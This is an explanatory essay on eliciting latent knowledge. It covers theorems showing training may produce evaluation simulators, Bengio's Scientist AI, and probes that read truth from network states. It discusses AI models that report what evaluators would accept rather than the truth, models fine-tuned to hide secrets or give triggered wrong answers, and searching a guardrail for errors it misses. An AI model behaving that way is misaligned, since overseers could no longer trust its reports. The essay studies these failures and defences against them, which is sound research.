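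For example, suppose the training data cover 1,000 vaults. In 50 of them, a thief has replaced the diamond with a rock of equal hardness, and the evaluator judges 45 of these safe. The evaluator is right about the other 950. An agent that always answers correctly matches the evaluator on 950 + 5 = 955 vaults. An agent that answers "safe" whenever it detects the rock matches on 950 + 45 = 995. The more accurate agent gets the lower score, and it can only catch up by learning when the evaluator is wrong.

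Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the evaluator gets a random 10% of vaults wrong, the correct answer is still the likeliest verdict for every vault, so the agent has nothing to gain from a false answer. This is reassuring for a system that only has to choose between "safe" and "gone". For a system that reports probabilities, even random mistakes matter. An agent trained with log loss on these verdicts learns the probability of the verdict. If its own probability that the diamond is safe is $b$, its best report is

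$$0.9\,b + 0.1\,(1-b) = 0.1 + 0.8\,b$$

With $b = 0.999$, the report is 0.899, so odds of 999 to 1 shrink to about 9 to 1. A developer who knows the error rate can reverse the formula and recover $b$. To reverse learnable mistakes, the developer would have to know which vaults the evaluator mislabels, and could then correct the labels instead.

The word "every" in the theorem depends on the agent being a perfect optimizer. A real network might miss a subtle or rare pattern in the evaluator's mistakes and so keep giving correct answers. This would presumably become less likely as networks get better at predicting people.

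### Perfect feedback during training

Developers could try to avoid mistakes altogether by training only on questions that their evaluators can answer reliably. Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the evaluator never errs on the training distributions but would err on some distribution outside them. In that case, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

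Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with a network that judges whether computer code is correct. It is trained on simple programs, which human engineers have labeled without error. Later it has to judge programs with bugs too subtle for those engineers to find. The proof compares two goals the network could have acquired, giving the correct answer or giving the answer an engineer would give. The same policy is best for both goals during training, so an agent that perfectly pursues engineers' approval gets a perfect score. The best policies differ when the bugs are subtle, and this agent then calls the faulty code correct. It is as skilled on these programs as an honest agent would be, but it uses its skill to predict the engineer's answer.

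This is the same choice between the direct translator and the human simulator, now with exact assumptions. More training data of the same kind can't help, because both agents already answer all of it correctly. Better evaluators reduce the number of situations in which the agents differ, but the agents still differ if the evaluator would be wrong in any situation.

### How much does the theorem rule out?

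The theorem depends heavily on its indifference condition. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either of them. If a method might produce any agent with a perfect score, it follows fairly directly that it might produce a bad one, provided a bad agent with a perfect score exists. The theorem shows that such an agent exists even when every piece of feedback is correct. Their abstract states more broadly that no training strategy based only on behavior produces an honest agent with certainty, but the proof needs the indifference condition.

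Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights in small steps, and from a given starting network, it reaches some solutions much more easily than others. If a pretrained network already represents whether code is correct, connecting that representation to the answer may take fewer changes than building a model of what engineers overlook. But a network pretrained on human writing has also been trained extensively to predict what people will say. The theorem isn't meant to settle which solution training will reach, and these two considerations don't settle it either.

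The theorem also shows only that training "may produce" an evaluation simulator, and it gives no probability. It would still hold if this happened once in a million runs, and under the same assumptions training may also produce an honest agent. So the theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on a network's answers about things nobody can check, but it isn't evidence that existing networks are evaluation simulators. Such evidence has to come from tests in which the experimenters know the truth and the simulated evaluator doesn't, as in the vault programs that Roger and colleagues built.

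Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's model and the true model have the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. This rules out label swapping, as well as the mismatched concepts that Wentworth and Lorell study and that Christiano and colleagues consider a central difficulty. The assumption makes the negative theorems more worrying, because honesty can fail even when the network and its developers share a vocabulary. But it also makes the positive theorem less useful. If a network tracks positions and materials but has no variable for "the diamond", it has no most probable value for that variable, so the definition of honesty doesn't apply. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear what an honest answer would be in that case.

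A developer could avoid the theorem's conclusion by finding a training method that reliably favors honest agents, which the penalties for complexity and discontinuity were meant to do. Bengio and colleagues instead have the network express hidden facts as sentences and use those sentences in its predictions, though they concede that this doesn't fully solve the problem.

Another option is to give feedback on more than behavior. In the theorem, the reward depends only on what the developers observe, and the honest agent and the evaluation simulator look identical whenever the developers know the truth. If the developers could also read what the network represents as probable, they could compare it with the network's answers about vaults that nobody has opened. If the diamond were gone, the evaluation simulator would represent it as gone but answer that it is safe, so its reward would differ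 from the honest agent's. Friedl and colleagues list feedback from methods that interpret a network's internal states as a direction for future work, and their theorems don't cover it.

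## Can explanations stated as facts make the posterior honest?

The Scientist AI is a proposed system that would estimate how probable statements are without pursuing goals of its own. Its main advocate is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan without equations, and Bengio and colleagues formalized it in 2026. The Scientist AI would learn from the same text as an ordinary language model, but with each training record marked as either stating a fact or only reporting that somebody made a claim.

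*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) called this rewriting of the data "truthification", and the 2026 paper calls it contextualization. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems get factual wording, such as "The Earth orbits the Sun." Nearly everything else becomes a communication act with a source and a date, as in "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025" that the Earth is accelerating upward. That record is true even though the claim it reports is false. Claims in scientific papers also become communication acts, as do utterances that can't be true or false, such as "Hello!"

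If a false statement were stored as a fact, no later evidence could lower its probability, because Bayes' rule treats an observed fact as certain. When an audience member asked Bengio about planted falsehoods, he answered that they would normally enter as things somebody wrote, which the system needn't treat as true. This helps only if the contextualization process works. Bengio and colleagues specify what that process must do but don't supply an algorithm, and they acknowledge that it may make rare errors.

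### One claim in the vault

Suppose inspector A writes that the diamond is in the vault. The dataset stores this as "Inspector A wrote on March 3: The diamond is in the vault." A network called the Explainer, which does the sampler's job, then proposes statements that could help explain this record. It must include the claim itself, stated as fact ("The diamond is in the vault"), as a latent variable. It may add others, such as "Somebody tampered with the sensors."

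The scorer is a second network, the Predictor. It gives the probability that these statements are true, and the probability of the record given each combination of answers. Suppose inspector A would write this sentence with probability 0.95 if the diamond is there, 0.90 if it is gone and someone tampered with the sensors, and 0.05 if it is gone and the sensors work. Later, technician B writes that somebody changed the sensor code. Suppose B would write that with probability 0.60 after tampering and 0.01 otherwise, and that the two reports are independent given what happened. All these numbers are invented.

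| What happened | Before the reports | After A's report | After both reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in the vault, sensors working | 0.90 | 0.975 | 0.441 |
| Diamond gone, sensors tampered with | 0.02 | 0.021 | 0.557 |
| Diamond gone, sensors working | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

B's report doesn't mention the diamond, but it lowers the probability that the diamond is there from 97% to 44%, because tampering would explain both reports. If someone asks whether an insurer will find the diamond next week, the system forecasts the answer under each combination and averages the forecasts, weighted by the combinations' probabilities. In practice, the Explainer draws a few sets of statements, the Predictor samples whether each statement is true, and the system averages over the samples. The Predictor can also answer without any stated explanation.

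Hu and colleagues score a chain of reasoning by the probability of its words. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues instead multiply the probabilities that each step is true given the steps before it, so length and phrasing shouldn't matter. That would remove the mismatch between the probability of a text and the probability that it is true, provided that the Predictor's number for "The diamond is in the vault" is the probability that the diamond is there.

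### Why the answers might be real beliefs

In a classical statistical model, researchers give a variable its meaning by supplying examples of its values, so they can't easily ask about a variable that nobody has observed. In the Scientist AI, every variable's name is a sentence, and observed and latent statements use the same words. A network that has learned what "diamond", "in" and "vault" mean from other sentences might understand a sentence that combines them, even if that sentence has never appeared as an observed fact. Bengio points out that language models already generalize in roughly this way.

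The second part of the argument is that a single fact, such as one about a chemical compound, can account for many claims in papers, patents and laboratory notes, while a model that treats the claims as basic has to account for each one separately. Popularity alone wouldn't make a claim probable. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that even if many people called the Earth flat, the system could find a better explanation in the group's psychology and culture, one that also fits everything else known about the planet. Because the Explainer has to include the claim itself among the possible causes, the Predictor must give it some probability even on subjects where the data contain no verified facts.

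Bengio and colleagues use the term "semantic anchoring" for their argument about why a network would give statements their ordinary meaning. The meaning it gives to "The diamond is in the vault" has to fit the statement's paraphrases and translations, what the statement implies and contradicts, and any relevant measurements. A meaning other than the ordinary one would have to fit all of these too, and describing it would presumably take extra information, so the training loss should favor the ordinary meaning.

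Finally, the loss is supposed to have a single minimum, at the Bayesian posterior. A Predictor at that minimum could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader.

These steps have very different standing. The 2026 paper reserves "theorem" and "proposition" for formal results and uses "claim", "argument" and "assumption" for informal ones:

| Step | Standing in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|
| The data separate facts from claims | Requirement, without an algorithm |
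| The posterior is the only minimum of the loss | Requirement |
| Facts play a central part in the best explanations | Assumption, argued informally |
| The Predictor allows for the intended meaning of each statement | Assumption, argued informally |
| The Predictor approaches the posterior on the questions it receives | Assumption |
| Confident departures from the posterior become rare | Proved, if the Predictor approaches the posterior |
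| The posterior favors no future over an equally probable mirror image of it | Proved |
| The Predictor's outputs match its internal states | Not claimed |

The proofs are sound but short, and most of the difficulty lies in the requirements and assumptions. The requirement about the loss is the most important of these for an honest posterior.

### What makes the minimum unique?

As the label-swapping example showed, a loss that measures only how well the system predicts observations can't have a unique minimum on latent statements. A Bayesian handles such a tie with a prior over the models. If the prior gives weight $w$ to the model with the ordinary labels (79% for the diamond after an "ok" reading) and the rest to the swapped one (21%), the posterior probability of the diamond is

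$$0.79\,w + 0.21\,(1-w)$$

With $w = 0.5$ this is 50%, and with $w = 0.99$ it is 78%. Each value of $w$ gives exactly one answer, so the loss can have a unique minimum, but only if it includes a prior that covers the latent statements.

The 2025 proposal would use GFlowNet-type losses, which have a unique optimum if the prior and the likelihood come from outside the network. But Bengio and colleagues say that in practice the same network that answers the questions may also have to estimate the likelihoods. Its answers would then be scored partly against its own other answers, and a coherent set of false answers can pass that kind of test.

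They also describe a smaller exception for questions that assume something impossible, such as that the diamond is both in the vault and outside it. The answer to such a question is a ratio of zero to zero, so any answer satisfies the loss, and the system would have to detect and reject these questions.

In the best case for semantic anchoring, a few verified facts can settle the label swap. Suppose guards open some vaults after an "ok" reading, find the diamond, and record this as a fact. The model with ordinary labels assigns a probability of 0.7 × 0.95, or 0.665, to an "ok" reading together with a diamond. The swapped model assigns 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18. Each such vault multiplies the odds in favor of the ordinary labels by about 3.7, and five multiply them by nearly 700.

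A rival meaning that agrees with every verified fact is much harder to exclude. Suppose "The diamond is in the vault" came to mean "The best available inspection would conclude that the diamond is in the vault." The two meanings differ only when a theft fools the best inspection, and no verified record describes such a theft correctly. Records of past mistakes help a little. If the data include vaults that inspectors called safe and later tests showed to be empty, the sentence can't just mean that inspectors say the diamond is there, but it could still mean that the later tests would conclude it is.

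Requiring consistency doesn't exclude the rival either. It would count against simulating an actual person, whose probabilities are often incoherent, but not against simulating a perfectly consistent inspector.

That leaves the prior. The Scientist AI's prior would favor short descriptions and halve a theory's weight for every extra bit. Let $b_F$ be the number of bits needed to describe a world model in which the sentence names the fact, and $b_A$ the number for a model in which it names what the best inspection would accept. Then

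$$\frac{P(\text{fact} \mid D)}{P(\text{acceptance} \mid D)} = 2^{\,b_A - b_F} \times \frac{p(D \mid \text{fact})}{p(D \mid \text{acceptance})}$$

where $D$ is the data. If both models predict the data equally well, the last ratio is 1 and only the lengths matter. Suppose a theft has fooled every inspection, and a system that uses the factual meaning gives the diamond a 2% chance of being there, while one that uses the other meaning gives it 99%. If the factual meaning is ten bits shorter, the posterior is about 2%. If it is ten bits longer, the posterior is about 99%.

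It's hard to say which would be shorter. Facts help cause beliefs and also explain measurements, so a good world model needs them. But people would have written most of the data, so the model also needs a detailed account of how people reach conclusions. In the proposals that Christiano and colleagues considered, a complexity penalty could discourage a human simulator because it counted the simulator's whole model of people. The Scientist AI would need such a model anyway, so letting the sentence refer to it might add only a few bits.

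Paul Christiano worried in 2016 that some theories with high posterior weight might fit the data but contain hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to this worry. Ten extra bits of instructions would make such a theory's prior probability 1,024 times lower, and they expect elaborate goals to need many more bits. This reply is stronger than the argument about meaning, because hidden goals are clearly an addition to a theory that already fits the data, while a different meaning for "in the vault" may not be.

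The 2026 paper acknowledges that data can't always distinguish causal models. In its harmless example, nothing observable shows whether mass in kilograms causes mass in pounds or the reverse. The paper also assumes that if the evidence leaves a sentence ambiguous, the Predictor will spread its probability over the possible meanings. If it weighted the two meanings of the diamond sentence equally, its answer would be about 50%, which would at least be a sign not to rely on it. Whether a trained network would assign probability to both meanings is an empirical question.

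### Does the impossibility theorem apply?

Friedl and colleagues say their results cover the Scientist AI. One of them, Francis Rhys Ward, also co-wrote the 2026 Scientist AI paper. They prove that even perfect feedback may produce an evaluation simulator if the training method is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training.

In the Scientist AI, the evaluator is the process that decides which statements count as facts. Suppose every statement it has stored as a fact is true, but it would accept a fake diamond as real if the fake passed every test. Then two Predictors would agree on every stored fact, one estimating whether a statement is true and the other estimating whether the evaluator would accept it. If the loss scores both equally, the theorem applies and training may produce either one.

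The required unique minimum is supposed to prevent this. If only the true posterior has zero loss, the training method isn't indifferent, and the theorem's conclusion doesn't follow. So the two papers don't contradict each other. But the stored facts can't distinguish the two Predictors, so the preference for the right one must come from the prior, the language or the way the network learns. The 2026 paper gives reasons to hope that they supply this preference but doesn't prove it.

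The theorem also assumes that the network and its developers share the same variables. The Scientist AI has to learn what its sentences mean, so in that respect its problem is harder than the one in the theorem.

The two papers also use different standards of honesty. Friedl and colleagues ask for an honest report, while Bengio and colleagues ask for one that is faithful to the posterior. A Predictor that reached the required minimum might therefore still not report what its internal states represent.

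### Can it withhold knowledge without lying?

Bengio claims that the remaining failure would be one-sided, not that he has solved the problem of latent knowledge. Suppose the system is trained on statements whose truth is certain, then labels other statements "true", "false" or "unknown". It might learn to recognize everything that follows from its data, or only what people could have worked out. In the second case, it would label some statements "unknown" even though it could deduce whether they are true. But Bengio argues that users can trust a confident "true" or "false", at least in the limit of enough data and computing power.

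Most questions about the future have no certain answer yet, so Bengio proposes asking about the posterior itself. Whether the diamond will be stolen may be uncertain, but the statement "The posterior probability of a theft is between 0.90 and 0.95" is already true or false, given the prior and the data. If the Predictor's error is at most 0.02, an output between 0.92 and 0.93 confirms the statement.

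The 2026 paper calls the one-sided property epistemic caution. Write $Q$ for the Predictor's answer and $P_n$ for the posterior given $n$ training records. At a chosen level $\rho$, the Predictor fails on a question if

$$Q > 1 - \tfrac{\rho}{2} \ \text{ and } \ P_n < 1 - \rho, \qquad \text{or} \qquad Q < \tfrac{\rho}{2} \ \text{ and } \ P_n > \rho$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, answering 97% when the posterior is 85% is a failure. Unconfident answers never count as failures, even an answer of 50% when the posterior is 99%.

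The proof takes two lines. Every failure involves a gap of more than $\rho/2$ between $Q$ and $P_n$, and the paper already assumes that gaps of any fixed size become vanishingly rare among the questions the system receives. That assumption would make excessive doubt rare as well. The result is one-sided because the definition of failure doesn't count excessive doubt, so the proof doesn't show that a real network's errors would lean towards doubt.

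Bengio and colleagues accept that a network with finite training may still answer some questions overconfidently. Rare errors matter more if something searches for them. One planned use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail that blocks another AI's actions when they seem too likely to cause harm. If the guardrail wrongly clears one harmful action in a million, an AI that searches through ten million harmful actions would find about ten that pass. Bengio raises this problem in the 80,000 Hours interview and compares it to jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a model's safeguards. As part of the proposed answer, the system would estimate how reliable each of its probabilities is and refuse the question when the estimate is too low. Those estimates would also have to stay accurate when an AI searches for errors in them.

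A level of caution that sounds strict can also allow large errors in a Bayesian calculation. With $\rho = 0.1$, if the posterior is 0.09 and the Predictor answers 0.001, the answer doesn't count as a failure, even though the odds are wrong by a factor of about 99. A smaller $\rho$ would rule this out, but a network with finite training may not meet it.

Withholding can also cause harm if Bayes' rule uses the withheld number. Suppose that tampering has a prior of 0.02, and that a gap in the access log is 9 times as likely with tampering as without it. After three nights of gaps, the posterior should be 94%. If the Predictor doubts its own knowledge and gives a gap a probability of 50% in both cases, the gaps don't change the posterior, which stays at 2%. Cautious likelihoods have then produced a confident error. The definition counts this as a failure if someone checks the final answer, so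 checking only the prior and likelihoods isn't enough.

The guarantee also fails if a statement is misunderstood, because Caution measures the distance between the Predictor and the posterior. Suppose both treat "The diamond is in the vault" as meaning that an inspection would find it there. After a theft that no inspection could detect, the Predictor can answer 99% and match the posterior exactly, but a person who reads the sentence normally will have been confidently told something false. The guarantee against lying therefore depends on the assumption about meaning, even with unlimited data and computing power.

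When an audience member asked which part of the program might prove hardest, Bengio chose this part, because the meaning of a latent variable might drift. Bengio has arguments against this, but they can't completely rule it out. Bengio suggested checking that the variables mean what they would mean to an ordinary language model. That should catch large drift, but it would be a weaker check on whether a variable represents a fact or what people would accept, because an ordinary model may itself confuse the two.

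### One misunderstanding, many errors

Bengio and colleagues argue that their safety case doesn't need a full solution to the problem of latent knowledge. A serious disaster would usually require many wrong answers that fit together, and they expect few possible Predictors to make exactly those errors. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to approve 100 harmful turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any one of these errors and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be

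$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

They say that the number is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

A shared misunderstanding would make the errors highly dependent. Suppose 1% of Predictors took "This reply is safe" to mean "A reviewer would judge this reply safe." If the harmful turns were subtle enough to fool a reviewer, all of those Predictors would approve all 10,000, so the fraction would be 1%. The paper acknowledges that a systematic misunderstanding of this kind could be dangerous, but argues that such cases should be rare and that training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. The second point is a good reason to doubt that training would produce a schemer. It is a weaker reason to doubt that training would produce an evaluation simulator, which needs no such reward and only has to fit the data as well as an honest Predictor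 does.

### Testing factual against attributed wording

Bengio and colleagues propose testing the assumption about meaning by presenting the same claim twice, once as a fact and once as something a person said, with no other change in wording. They also suggest checking whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, whether they are consistent when one statement implies or contradicts another, and whether factual wording still works on subjects where the training data contained almost nothing but claims. Researchers could also read samples from the Explainer to see whether its explanations actually rely on facts.

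For the proverb about lightning, a good Predictor should give a low probability to "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" and a high one to "Somebody wrote that lightning never strikes the same place twice." Passing would show that the factual wording doesn't just measure popularity. But a Predictor that reported expert opinion would also pass. Separating truth from the opinion of the best evaluator takes a case in which that evaluator is wrong and the experimenters know it:

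| Statement in factual wording | Predictor reports the truth | Predictor reports expert opinion | Predictor reports popular opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning never strikes the same place twice | Low | Low | High |
| The diamond is in the vault (after a theft that fools every inspector) | Low | High | High |

Roger and colleagues' vault programs could supply such thefts, but the true answers for them would have to stay out of the training data. Otherwise a Predictor could pass the test by learning what this type of theft looks like, and might still fail on a new type.

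The 2026 paper reports no experiments of its own and leaves tests of contextualization, caution and meaning to future work. It proposes training the Predictor from scratch, but suggests that fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data could provide early evidence. The 2025 proposal cites experiments in which GFlowNets learned causal explanations of data. The explanations were specialized theories, short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models, and Bengio and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown how to scale them up. An experiment by Damiano Fornasiere, Bengio and others, cited in the 2026 paper, found that language models can recognize noise added to their internal activations, but it didn't test the meaning of factual statements.

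Potash found that averaging over explanations usually didn't improve on the direct answer in ordinary language models. This is the closest evidence on the question, but it doesn't refute the proposal, because those models weren't trained on contextualized data or with the Scientist AI's loss.

### Beliefs that no statement expresses

Even if every sentence kept its ordinary meaning, the network might know things it never states. Bengio and colleagues concede that internal representations could hold beliefs that no statement expresses. The network might also complete a deduction in its hidden layers without revealing it, which their definition of caution permits.

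In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues compare the Predictor to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but also makes quick, useful guesses about how water will move, and may be unable to explain them. They expect the Predictor to make some predictions of this kind.

They hope that training will put most of the important knowledge into words. Stated explanations affect the final prediction, so the loss rewards explanations that help and penalizes those that conflict with one another. But the Predictor sees the question as well as the explanations. If the question includes the vault's source code, the Predictor could lower its forecast for the diamond based on the line that alters the sensors, even if the explanation doesn't mention tampering. The forecast would then be good, but a person who read only the explanation wouldn't learn about the tampering.

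Conversely, the hidden layers could register the altered line without any effect on the forecast or the explanation. Training can correct the forecast if it is then wrong, because the loss penalizes the error. But if the forecast already matches the posterior for the training data, for example because the network learned about the theft from an earlier source outside that dataset, the loss is zero and produces no correction.

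## Can the posterior be computed from internal states instead?

A probe could replace the scorer by converting the network's internal state, recorded after the network is given the vault's data and a hypothesis, into a probability that the hypothesis is true. This may recover information that the output lacks, although Villuri and colleagues found that, on their logic task, the margin between YES and NO already contained most of the information.

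The posterior itself is the easiest number to read from internal states, once the network has seen all the data. Reading the prior and the likelihoods separately is harder because most truth probes are trained only on settled facts labeled true or false. A likelihood of 0.9 for a gap in the access log instead describes how often the gap occurs, nine nights out of ten. Reading the posterior directly avoids this problem, but the network then combines the evidence internally, and nobody can check how it does so.

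### Correcting for the base rate

Researchers usually train probes on about equal numbers of true and false statements, but most of the hypotheses a sampler proposes will be false. Suppose one in ten is true, and the probe gives a hypothesis a score of 0.8. If the probe is calibrated on its balanced training set, true statements with that score outnumber false ones there four to one. For example, 40 out of every 1,000 true statements might score 0.8, and 10 out of every 1,000 false ones. A batch of 1,000 true and 9,000 false hypotheses would then contain 40 true and 90 false ones with that score, so the hypothesis has only a 31% chance of being true.

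Write $s$ for the probe's score and $\pi$ for the share of proposed hypotheses that are true. The corrected probability $P$ satisfies

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

In the example, the posterior odds are 4 × 1/9, or 0.44, which is again a probability of 0.31. The probe's odds serve as a likelihood ratio, with the internal state as the evidence and the base rate as the prior.

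The correction works only if the probe is calibrated. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that the correction doesn't change the size of an error in the log-odds. If the score should have been 0.7, the corrected probability should have been 0.21, and the odds are too high by a factor of 1.7 both before and after the correction.

The correction also assumes that only the proportion of true statements has changed. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) calls this label shift and gives the example of a disease that is more common in one place than another but has the same symptoms in both. The assumption could easily fail for hypotheses, because the false statements in a training set may be as plain as "Paris is in Italy", while a sampler proposes falsehoods that fit the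 data. If 40 out of every 1,000 false hypotheses also score 0.8, the batch contains 360 with that score, and the probability stays at 10%. Training the sampler on the probe's scores would make this worse, because the sampler would learn to produce falsehoods that the probe overrates.

If the assumption holds, we can estimate the base rate $\pi$ without labels. Suppose a probe marks 70% of true statements, 20% of false statements and 25% of the proposed hypotheses as true. Then $0.7\pi + 0.2(1-\pi) = 0.25$, so $\pi$ is 0.1. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) addresses this kind of estimation and notes that overconfident classifiers need recalibrating first.

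The base rate should describe the whole batch of hypotheses. If the network's internal state already reflects the rarity of tampering, multiplying by a prior of 0.02 for tampering would count that rarity twice.

### Combining several readings

Someone might read the network at several layers, or after several wordings of the hypothesis. If the readings are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true, their odds multiply:

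$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \prod_{i} \frac{s_i}{1-s_i}$$

Three readings of 0.8 would give odds of 64/9 and a probability of 0.88. But neighboring layers contain much of the same information. If the second and third readings only repeat the first, the correct probability is still 0.31. A safer method is to train one classifier on all the readings together, so that it can learn how much each one adds.

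Multiplying the readings also gives the wrong answer when each reading already includes the earlier evidence. In the access-log example, each gap favors tampering by 9 to 1, so three gaps should multiply the odds by 9³, or 729. If someone reads the network's state after every night, and the state retains the evidence from earlier nights, the readings would be 9, 81 and 729. The last reading is already the correct total, but the product of all three is 531,441, because it counts the first gap three times and the second twice.

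### Searching without labels

An influential early method needed no labels at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, relied on the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the network's internal state for each text, then subtracts the average state for all the "Yes" texts or all the "No" texts, so that the answer word itself is less of a clue. Finally, it fits a linear probe $p$ that minimizes

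$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \big[\,p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\,\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2 \Big)$$

where $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the "Yes" and "No" texts for question $i$. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second rules out the lazy solution of answering 0.5 every time.

That second term makes the probe a poor source of posteriors. If the right probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, outputting them adds 0.09 to the loss, while outputting 1 and 0 adds nothing. The loss is therefore lowest when the probe outputs 1 and 0, whatever the evidence. Swapping true and false in all the probe's outputs also leaves the loss unchanged, so in their tests Burns and colleagues used whichever labeling was more accurate.

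Across ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after recalibration and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. These averages exclude one model that had trained on most of the test datasets. Burns and colleagues also added wrongly answered questions before each prompt. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA didn't fall, and was 83.8% with the misleading prompts.

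A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proved that a probe can reach zero loss without tracking truth. Let $h$ be any yes–no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and set $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The two probabilities add up to one and one of them is zero, so the loss is zero. The property a probe finds therefore depends on which properties are prominent in the internal states.

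They showed that this happens in practice with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and film reviews. When they ended each prompt with a random choice of "Banana" or "Shed", many of the probes learned to detect the word, and accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%. When they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. In a subtler version, Alice sorted texts by topic but always gave wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the probes then gave Alice's wrong answer on companies, although they differed from the other probes only in their random starting weights.

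Adding more rules of logic or probability is unlikely to fix this because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, the beliefs of a simulated person can satisfy those rules too. Consistency checks on internal states therefore have the same limit as checks on outputs.

### Training on honest answers

Probes trained on labels did better in their experiments and were reliable throughout. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models to test a harder question, whether a probe trained where a model answers truthfully still works where it doesn't. They fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for instance, a model prompted with Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They made 96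 such models, one for each pairing of eight base models with 12 datasets.

A probe trained only on Alice's questions could learn either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are the same on those questions. This is a small-scale version of the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator. Probes on the middle layers mostly learned the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where the probe did nearly as well as at its best layer. This rule worked well here, but it is not guaranteed to work on other models.

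In the hardest test, they trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. They measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance each probe recovered:

$$\frac{\text{AUC of the probe} - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53}$$

The best probe had an AUC of 0.79 and recovered 75% of the gap. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% when trained on the same easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, which is the method's intended use.

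A model probably has to work out the true sum before it can judge Bob's sums, which would make the truth easy to find. But Bob judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another only by looking for a negation word, which doesn't require the right answer. The best probe still recovered 86% of the gap on that task, so these models kept representing the truth even where Bob's answer didn't depend on it. However, the models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and the experimenters could grade even the hardest questions.

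A probe can also be used to flag suspect outputs rather than replace them. Mallen and colleagues recorded the usual pattern of probe scores across layers for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the scores for each new question departed from it. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of about 0.95, without any examples of false answers. A Bayesian system could use such a flag to mark a score as unreliable before including it in the calculation.

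### True, false or neither

A probe with only two labels must classify every statement as true or false, even when the network knows nothing about it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) adds a third label, "neither", for such statements. Its method, sAwMIL, fits three linear probes, each separating one label from the other two, and combines their scores into three probabilities. The method also uses every token, because the truth of "The city of Riga is in Latvia" can't be determined until the last word.

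A model can't know whether a statement about invented names is true, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." In tests on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, two-label probes often confidently called such statements true or false, even though the probes could abstain. A three-label probe did best overall and transferred better between statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The directions it found for "true" and "false" were not opposites, so low support for a claim isn't the same as support for its negation.

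This distinction would help a Bayesian system. Suppose a two-label probe assigns an unfamiliar hypothesis a probability of 0.95. Correcting for a base rate of 0.1 gives 0.68. But if the network has no information about the hypothesis, the probe's output should not change the odds, and the probability should stay at 0.1. The test may be easier than the real problem, though, because a probe could learn to recognize invented names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need checking against more natural examples.

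They also use conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels and guarantees that the set contains the right one with, say, 90% probability. The guarantee holds on average over many statements like those used for calibration. A set containing only "true" therefore doesn't mean that a particular hypothesis has a 90% chance of being true, so we can't use 90% as its probability in Bayes' rule.

### Asking a second network

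All of these probes answer one fixed question. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer any question about another model's internal states. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. They reserve some placeholder tokens in the copy's prompt and add a recorded state to each one just after the second layer:

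$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $h$ is the copy's own state at the placeholder and $v$ is the recorded state. The rest of the prompt is an ordinary question, such as "Is this statement true?" Dividing by the length of $v$ keeps the inputs at a steady size, but it discards anything that the length encodes, which could include confidence.

The training set had about a million examples. Some asked about a model's instructions, some were yes–no classification tasks, and the rest asked for the words just before or after the recorded states. Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to hide something. In one test, each model hinted at a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal states. In another test, models had learned facts about 100 invented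 people. Given only the states produced by a person's name, oracles for open models got about 14% of the facts right, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%.

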